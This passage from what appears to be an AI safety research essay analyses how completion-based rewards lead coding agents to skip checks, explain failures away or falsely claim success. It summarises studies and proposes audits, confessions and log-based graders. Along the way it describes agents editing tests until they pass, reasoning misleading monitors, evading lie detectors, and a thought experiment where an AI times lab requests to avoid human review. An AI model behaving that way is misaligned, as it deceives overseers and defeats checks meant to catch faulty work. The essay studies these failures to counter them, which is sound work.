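Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated each piece of reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers rated 50 examples from one setting for comparison. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46.

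The prompt probably encouraged some of this. In every setting except HarmBench, it asked the model for the right answer before taking it through the constitution, so the model had already committed to an answer. When the researchers simply told the models to follow the constitution, compliance improved, but in most settings it still fell over training and motivated reasoning still rose. They ran each experiment only once, with a single base model.

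Like a completion-based reward, the training rewarded a conclusion without constraining the reasoning behind it. The model learned to argue for that conclusion even when doing so went against its instructions. An agent trained to claim completion might similarly reason away a failed check, even if it is later told to report every failure.

However, these models were explaining away an instruction, while our agent has to explain away a fact. Running the refund tests on the old code would refute the excuse about the server, but no test can prove that a person should take a smaller reward now. Motivated reasoning may be harder to sustain when a test can refute it. The models' training also opposed the constitution on every question, while a completion-based reward conflicts with honesty only when the work is flawed.

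Howe and Carroll also tested whether the justifications would mislead a monitor. They asked the original Llama model whether each answer followed the constitution, first showing it only the answer and then adding the reasoning. As training progressed, there were more violations that the monitor caught from the answer alone but approved after reading the reasoning. Total violations also grew, so this doesn't prove that each justification became more persuasive. The reasoning misled Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in at most two of 60 cases. A small model used as a grader may therefore do better if it sees only the test results and the claim, without the agent's justifications.

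### Whether believing the excuse helps to deceive

People also talk themselves into convenient beliefs. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that self-deception evolved because it makes deceiving others easier. People who believe their own false story don't show the signs of conscious lying. They also avoid the mental effort of keeping the truth and the lie apart, and may face less retaliation if others discover the falsehood. An experiment, *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load*, supports the point about effort, though it relied on participants' own reports of effort.

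Other researchers questioned the theory that the main purpose of self-deception is to deceive others. Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, argues that self-deception may have evolved for its direct benefits to the individual. McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011), in *Protesting too much*, object that the theory ignores whether listeners find self-deceivers credible and the moral discomfort people feel when they deceive. Fridland (2011), in *Reviewing the logic of self-deception*, argues that the theory makes it harder to explain why self-deception is so easy and common.

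Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, accepts the theory where an audience can detect lies, but argues that psychologists apply it too widely. In his view, a plain bias requires only one representation of a fact, while self-deception requires two, one accurate and one distorted. The part of the mind that has the accurate one must also control what the other part receives.

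Pinker also argues that, without an audience, it is better to change how you act on a belief than to distort the belief. If you always dress too warmly, it is better to change your rule about when to wear a sweater than to make your thermometer read five degrees too high, because the false reading would also lead you to leave your plants outside on a freezing night.

The same argument applies to the agent. It can learn to claim completion after a failed refund test while still representing the refund code as broken. If it came to believe the server caused the failure, it would stop trying to repair the code, which would lower its reward when hidden tests score its work. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments fit this, since training changed what their models reported more than what they represented.

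Harnad (2011), in *Deceiving ourselves about self-deception*, asked why unconscious robots would bother to misinform themselves in order to misinform others. He was writing about the role of consciousness in people, but the question is practical for an AI model. The answer depends on whether anything in training makes a knowing lie easier to detect or more heavily penalized than a sincere error.

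A grader that reads only the final report can't distinguish a lying agent from a self-deceived one, because both write "the change is complete". A monitor that reads the chain of thought can, if the lying agent writes that the refunds are broken and the self-deceived one writes that the server is slow. A probe that detected belief could also distinguish them. If a developer used the monitor or the probe to assign reward, an agent would gain an advantage by believing its own excuse, as people do in von Hippel and Trivers's theory.

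There is little reason to expect lying to strain a model the way it strains people, since the model doesn't have to hold its lie in memory. Everything it has written remains in its context. A short lie may even take less text than an elaborate excuse. Lying could still become harder over a long task, where later statements have to agree with the lie.

Developers decide whether to penalize lies more than honest mistakes. A grader that deducts reward only for knowing falsehoods favors a model that explains away a failed check, and so does honesty training that teaches a model only to avoid saying what it believes to be false. Both resemble the moral discomfort that McKay and colleagues describe in people.

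The theory therefore gives little reason to expect self-deception when the grader reads only the agent's reports, and more reason when developers try to detect or punish lies. But training doesn't always find the best strategy, and it can reinforce excuses that have no advantage over lies because the agent makes excuses more often than it lies.

### Training against deceptive thoughts

A developer might try to prevent concealment by training the agent never to think about deceiving anyone. But this training doesn't remove the benefit of deception, and an agent with general problem-solving skills may still find a way to get that benefit without having any single thought that looks deceptive.

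A thought experiment shows how this could happen. An AI sends instructions to a biology laboratory and notices that long ones cause delays. The delays occur because people are reviewing them, but training has blocked thoughts about evading review, so the AI keeps getting stuck. It then translates the problem into an abstract network of points and connections, a method that has worked well for it on other problems. It searches the network and finds a solution, which is to send the instructions on a certain weekday after a dozen smaller requests. The AI has avoided careful review, although it had no thoughts about deceiving people while working in the network. Blocking the method would also make the AI worse at solving ordinary problems.

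The story is deliberately fanciful, and an AI blocked from one route would probably find something more mundane than a search through an abstract network. When a test fails, an agent can already take such a route by asking whether the environment caused the failure. Developers can't train this question away because it is a normal and useful part of debugging. An agent trained never to think "I will hide this failure" can still ask it and stop at the first convenient answer.

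Developers can also train an agent to report its reasoning faithfully instead of only penalizing deceptive thoughts. That would help with a cover story, but much less with motivated reasoning, because the agent would faithfully report that it thought the server was slow. A more direct remedy is to stop rewarding deception. This is easier for a coding task, where a developer can run the refund tests independently, than for the open-ended scientific work in the thought experiment.

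### Whether false reasoning makes a model more dishonest

Training that rewards an agent's excuses might make the agent dishonest in general, so that it also tells outright lies. In 2026, researchers looked for this effect by training models on their own false reasoning. They had Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, read 400 blog posts, infer each author's gender, argue for its answer and commit to it. It was wrong 29% of the time. The researchers trained some copies on its correct responses and others on its wrong ones. In a second version, they used only correct responses, but for some copies they reversed the final answer and left the reasoning unchanged.

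They then tested the copies on unrelated tasks, including 90 questions on subjects censored in China. Training on false answers had almost the same effect as training on true ones. Four sets of copies repeated the Chinese government's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original model, whether their training answers were true or false. A second model, Gemma 3 27B, gave a similar result.

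Many of the false answers may have been honest mistakes, so the researchers also selected 34 responses that were persuasive but wrong. In 74% of these cases, a probe could recover the author's true gender from the model's activations, which suggested that the model had information that contradicted its answer. Training on these responses made the model repeat the government's framing more often but didn't change its results on a test of lying under pressure.

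The researchers suggest that current models behave dishonestly in particular situations but have no stable disposition to deceive. In their experience, models that oversell their work act embarrassed when someone points it out, then do it again. A person would more often become defensive or cover it up.

This is weak evidence about agents. The probe was trained on posts labelled with the author's gender, so it may have picked up clues in the activations that the model itself never used to form a belief, and there were only 34 examples. Most importantly, the model gains nothing by guessing a stranger's gender wrongly, whereas an agent that explains away a failed test protects its reward. The researchers suggest that general deception may require longer tasks in which the model repeatedly succeeds at concealing something, and completion-based training on long tasks could provide those conditions.

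### A separate habit within misreporting

An agent that reasons a failure away has run the check and seen the result, but its report is false in the way that matters to the company. This is misreporting rather than avoiding the evidence, so *m* should include it. It is still worth measuring separately from knowing lies, because the two may start at different rates and respond to different remedies.

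Let *d* be the share of failed checks that the agent explains away before claiming success. Knowing lies then make up the remaining *m* − *d*. If training can adjust the log-odds of each option against admission separately, the two-decision model gives

push on explaining away = *d*(1 − *m*)(1 − *s*)*p*

push on knowing lies = (*m* − *d*)(1 − *m*)(1 − *s*)*p*

Whichever is more common at the start, explaining away failures or lying about them, grows faster. Suppose the agent starts by explaining away 10% of failures, lying about 2% and admitting 88%. By the time it explains away 95%, it admits about 4.9% and lies about only 0.14%. A developer who tested for knowing lies would see a large improvement in honesty, even though the company would receive a false report after nearly every failed check. If the starting rates were reversed, lies would displace excuses. Models that have already had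 honesty training seem more likely to start with excuses. The many dismissals in *FeatureArc* are consistent with this, though they come from models that had finished training.

Explaining failures away also affects whether the agent checks. With *p* at 0.5 and *k* at 0.02, checking lowers this agent's average reward by only about 0.04, so it has little reason to avoid the test suite. Its logs will therefore still contain the timeouts, and an engineer can find them and run the refund tests on the old code, which the agent didn't do.

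## Rewards that make checking and honest reporting pay

A developer can fix a completion-based reward by inspecting some of the finished work and giving some reward for honest reports of failure. Together, these changes give the agent the most reward for checking its work and reporting honestly, if the inspection rate and the reward for reporting failure are set suitably.

### Audits and a reward for admission

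Suppose the developer of the payments agent *audits* a random half of the rollouts by running the full test suite after the agent has filed its report. This exposes a false claim with probability *d*, here 0.5, whether or not the agent knew the claim was false. An exposed false claim earns −*L* instead of 1, an admission earns *a*, and a true claim earns 1. Let *r* be the probability that the agent can repair a fault it has found, with no further loss of reward.

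| Course | Average reward | *p* = 0.5, *k* = 0.02, *d* = 0.5, *L* = 1, *a* = 0.3, *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Skip and claim | 1 − *pd*(1 + *L*) | 0.50 |
| Check and misreport | 1 − *pd*(1 + *L*) − *k* | 0.48 |
| Check and admit | 1 − *p*(1 − *a*) − *k* | 0.63 |
| Check, repair if possible, otherwise admit | 1 − *p*(1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) − *k* | 0.77 |

An agent that has just seen the refund tests fail earns *a* by admitting it and 1 − *d*(1 + *L*) on average by claiming success. Admission therefore beats misreporting when

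*a* > 1 − *d*(1 + *L*)

Before the agent has run the suite, checking and admitting beats skipping when

*p*[*a* − 1 + *d*(1 + *L*)] > *k*

The bracket is the amount by which the reward for admission exceeds the reward for misreporting, so any reward that satisfies the second condition also satisfies the first. A reward can satisfy the first but not the second, because if admission is only slightly better than misreporting, the gain is too small to justify the forty minutes the suite takes. In the example the bracket is 0.3, and half of that is 0.15, well above 0.02.

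With these values and no repair, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flaw is above about 7%, so an honest agent skips the suite only on changes that are very unlikely to break anything. It now gains the most from checking when a flaw is likely, which is when it previously lost the most. Repair also becomes valuable, because it turns an admission worth 0.3 into a true claim worth 1.

*d* and *L* affect these averages only through the product *d*(1 + *L*), so a developer can audit less often if it penalizes more. With *a* at 0.3, admission earns a higher average reward than misreporting if *L* is above 0.4 when audits expose half of all false claims, above 6 when they expose one in ten, and above 69 when they expose one in a hundred. But very rare audits make training noisy. Suppose seven rollouts in a group of eight make false claims and the eighth admits failure. If audits expose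 one false claim in a hundred, there is a 93% chance that all seven go undetected, and an update on that group alone would favour the false claims.

An inaccurate audit also penalizes agents that did the work and reported it truthfully, and they lose more as the penalty *L* grows. Suppose a language model judged every rollout, caught a fifth of the false claims and wrongly flagged one true claim in twenty as false. *L* would then have to be above 2.5 to deter false claims, and at *L* = 3 a true claim would earn an average reward of only 0.8.

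### Why the penalty has to reach unchecked claims

If the developer excuses any agent that didn't know its claim was false, skipping the check earns 1 again, compared with 0.63 for checking and admitting any failure. The lie-only penalty λ leaves the same loophole.

A milder policy doesn't work much better. Suppose exposed lies still earn −1, but an exposed false claim that the agent never checked earns nothing. Skipping the check then earns 0.75. An agent that checks and admits the faults it finds earns less than that, and one that can repair two faults in five earns only 0.02 more. For an honest agent, the penalty for unchecked false claims affects whether checking earns more than skipping, but the penalty for lies doesn't. A developer may have other reasons to penalize lies more heavily, but doing so won't encourage an honest agent to run its tests.

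An agent can avoid the penalty for a mistaken claim, which is as large as the penalty for a lie, by reporting that refunds are untested. If the grader also gives a reward of *a* for that admission, the agent does better to claim completion without a check only when *p* is below (1 − *a*) ÷ [*d*(1 + *L*)]. This threshold is 70% in the example, which is far too lenient for a payments service. With a larger penalty, the agent must be more confident in untested work before claiming it is complete. Raising *L* to 3 lowers the threshold to 35%, and raising it to 13 lowers the threshold to 10%.

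### Paying too much for admission

An agent can also admit failure without having tried. Suppose the grader gives the same reward *a* for every admission. At *a* = 0.3, giving up at once earns 0.3, while doing the task, checking it and repairing what can be repaired earns 0.77. The difference of 0.47 has to outweigh the effort of doing the work. At *a* = 0.8 the difference is only 0.12, or 0.07 if nine in ten attempts are flawed. A generous reward for admissions may therefore lead agents to give up early on hard tasks, where persistence would be most useful.

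A high *a* weakens the incentive to repair in the same way. Trying a repair that works two times in five is worth 0.28 at *a* = 0.3 but only 0.08 at *a* = 0.8. A value of 0.28 would justify a long search through the refund code, while 0.08 might justify only a quick look.

It is usually better to raise the penalty for false claims than to raise the reward for admissions. With *d* at 0.5 and *L* at 1, checking beats skipping for any *a* above 0.04. A grader could also base the reward for an admission on what it contains. An agent has to do the work and run the suite to report "Refunds in dinars fail, and the fault is in the refund code", but it can report "I could not complete this" without doing either. Rewarding only the first kind of admission would remove the gain from giving up, but it would be unfair to an agent that really was blocked at the start, so the grader has to know which tasks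 are impossible.

### How long a better reward takes to work

The payoffs rank the courses of action, but training starts from the agent's existing habits. An agent that misreports at rate *m* gains *p*(1 − *m*)[*a* − 1 + *d*(1 + *L*)] − *k* by checking instead of skipping. With the values above and no repair, that is positive only if *m* is below about 87%. An agent that conceals nearly every failure makes almost no use of the test results, so running the tests still lowers its expected reward. Training will lower *m* as long as the agent sees some failures, and checking becomes worthwhile once *m* falls below the threshold.

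In the two-decision model, an agent that starts by skipping 30% of checks and concealing 2% of failures skips only 10% of checks after about 76 updates under the new reward. If a completion-based reward has already taught the agent to skip 99% of its checks, bringing that down to 50% takes about 850 updates under the new reward, whereas the old reward raised it from 30% to 99% in about 230. Recovery is slow because the agent so seldom runs the suite that training has few honest checks to reinforce. A developer who discovers the problem late could speed up recovery by having the scaffolding start the suite in some rollouts.

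### Training on tasks that cannot be done

OpenAI thought that fallible graders might have encouraged o3's false claims. When it trained gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 release, it added tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks that the agent couldn't finish, for example because it had no network access or the job was far too large. In others, a tool was switched off or returned errors, or the user asked about an image that wasn't there.

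| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deception on coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deception when browsing tools are broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deception when an image is missing | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model abstains (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

OpenAI also ran a monitor over the models' reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of ordinary use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On a test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it found 84% of the deceptive conversations.

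These are large improvements, but the first three tests closely resemble the training tasks. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a benchmark from other researchers shown in the last row. None of the four measures counts unnecessary admissions, so they can't show whether the model had also begun to give up on tasks it could have done.

The improvement didn't extend to every setting. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the outside group Apollo Research gave models a goal and recorded whether they reported a false value. GPT-5 did so in 3% of rollouts, or 21% when the prompt strongly emphasized the goal, and it usually stood by the false value when audited. o3 did so in 0% and 1% of rollouts, respectively, although it was more deceptive than GPT-5 on Apollo's other tests and on average.

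A later model shows how other rewards can compete with the reward for admitting a problem. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of ordinary traffic, slightly less than GPT-5, but it was more likely than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. OpenAI found that some of the prompts had strict output requirements, such as giving only an integer, and that the model had prioritized following the format over abstaining. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that concealment fell when they removed a fixed answer format. If one part of the reward favors giving an integer and another favors saying that the image is missing, the agent will learn whichever is rewarded more.

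Impossible tasks are convenient for training because the developer built the obstacle and knows that any claim of success is false. In the formulas, *p* and *d* are both 1, so no one has to audit the work. However, the agent usually meets the obstacle whether or not it looks for faults. For example, a broken browsing tool returns an error as soon as the agent tries to use it. This training should therefore lower *m*, but it gives the agent little reason to run an optional test suite.

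It could even have the opposite effect if a completion-based reward still applies to ordinary tasks. If we use the two coding rates as rough values of *m* and set *p* to 0.5 and *k* to 0.02, the reward an agent gives up by checking rises from about 0.29 to 0.44 as *m* falls from 47% to 17%. Nobody has tested whether this made OpenAI's models skip more checks.

The file reviews in OverclaimBench suggest that models often still fail to disclose skipped work after this training. Smyth and colleagues found that the three GPT-5.6 models, released after OpenAI introduced the new training, gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews and explicitly claimed full coverage in 48.4%. Without results for o3 on the same reviews, we can't say whether the training helped a little, did nothing or made the reports worse.

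Smyth and colleagues doubt that any narrow correction will be enough, because they think the pressure to appear finished is present throughout later training. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that after standard safety training, misalignment caused by reward hacking disappeared in chat-like tests but persisted in tests of agents.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes later, broader improvements to training, from the composition of the early data to grading during reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but the flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so the drop doesn't show whether false completion claims became less common. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating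 information in its chain of thought. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, part of the drop could have come from misbehaviour it missed.

### A separate report for confessing

Rewarding a report for finished work conflicts with using the same report to disclose failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to separate the two aims by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second report, called a *confession*, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps any reward it got by cheating.

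In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled each sentence with the required word count, whether or not the sentence had that many words. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. If it misbehaved in half of the cases, it hid about 9% of its misbehaviour, and if it misbehaved in a tenth, it hid about 44%. In another experiment, OpenAI had a weak model judge both the answers and the confessions. The answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the judge, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed in nearly all the cases where it had not complied. OpenAI thinks this is because a truthful account backed by evidence is easier to produce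 than a consistent false one. The experiments were small, and OpenAI presents them as a proof of concept.

Confessions avoid the problem with a high *a*. Confessing doesn't earn an agent the reward for the main task, so the developer can reward honesty heavily without encouraging the agent to give up. But confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it," as OpenAI puts it, and a false claim in the main report still earns the full reward.

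Confessions can reveal only what the agent knows. Almost all the missed confessions came from cases where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. An agent that never ran the payments suite doesn't know about the refund mismatch in dinars, so even a fully honest confession won't mention it.

Yet the agent's context shows that the suite never ran. If the agent must count testing the change as an implicit instruction when it confesses, an honest agent will report that it didn't test the change, and an engineer can then run the suite. A confession can therefore reveal that a check was skipped, but not what the check would have found. This works only for checks that the agent or the reward model identifies. An agent may also lose track of which files it opened during a review of several hundred. OpenAI didn't report separate results for skipped checks,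 so we don't know how reliably a model would confess to them.

Confessions may also affect whether the agent checks at all. An agent that can claim success in the main report and confess afterwards loses only *k* by checking. If learning to confess also makes its main reports more honest, a completion-based reward will again penalize it for checking. A developer could create a similar problem by auditing the rollouts in which the agent confesses and cutting their reward, because the agent would then have a reason to stop confessing or to avoid finding anything to confess.

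### Graders that compare claims with the log

A stricter grader can require the log to support the claim, rather than only checking that the report doesn't contradict the log. In the payments example, it would reward "the change is complete" only if the log showed the full test suite passing after the agent's last edit. An agent that skipped the tests would earn nothing for that claim, even if its work was sound.

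Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested rules of this kind on a task in which an agent matched customer orders with delivery records. The agent saw a score equal to the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could inflate the score by removing unfinished orders from the list, or by marking an order complete without an entry citing that order's delivery records. The second trick resembles claiming completion without checking. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, tried at least one of the two in 14 of 60 runs without being told to. In another 35 runs, it failed through honest mistakes.

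A grader can learn little from the final report alone, because an agent that has removed half of the orders can still describe the rest truthfully. Kezendirane compared graders that also had the full log of actions. Some of them were also given a summary of how each action had changed the list and the completion marks.

| Grader | Attempts at cheating caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
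|---|---|---|
| Two fixed rules applied to the log | 14 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, log only | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, log and summary | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, log and summary, prompt listing the two tricks | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, log and summary, prompt defining cheating by its effect | 4 | 0 |

The rules' perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because they apply the same definitions that Kezendirane used to label the cheating. It still shows that a program can enforce a requirement for evidence with little compute once someone has written it down. The table also shows the danger of using a weak model as the grader. With the first prompt, the small Llama model flagged more than half of the honest failures, and in training each of those flags would penalize an agent that had not cheated.

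Neither the rules nor the stronger model, Gemini, caught a trick that nobody had described to them. In some scripted runs, the agent added extra orders to its list and completed them, which raised the share marked complete. Gemini usually described the extra work correctly but didn't flag it in any of five runs, or in any of 25 more that Kezendirane created to confirm the result. Given only the log, the small Llama model flagged all 25 new runs and none of 25 similar honest ones, but its explanations were always wrong. They described the agent as removing orders when it had added them.

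Kezendirane studied only detection and trained no agent on these signals. If a rule used in training blocked only the known tricks, the unknown ones would earn the most reward of any form of cheating, if the agent ever tried them. For example, a payments agent under a rule about the test suite might edit the tests until they passed. The developer therefore has to require an unmodified suite, and to keep the log out of the agent's reach, as the simulator did in Kezendirane's experiments.

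Some graders use the model's internal activity instead. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training with lie detectors taught models either to be honest or to evade the detectors, depending on the set-up.

A log also can't show that well-supported work is correct. Many of the honest failures in Kezendirane's runs cited the right delivery records but got the quantities wrong. Only an audit of the finished work will catch such a mistake, but the log can help the developer decide which claims to audit. Suppose the developer audits every claim that lacks a passing run of the full suite, and only a small sample of the others. An audit then exposes every unchecked false claim, so skipping the check earns zero in the running example, while checking and admitting failure still earns 0.63. As the agent learns to run the suite, fewer of its claims lack a test result, so the developer has fewer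 to audit.
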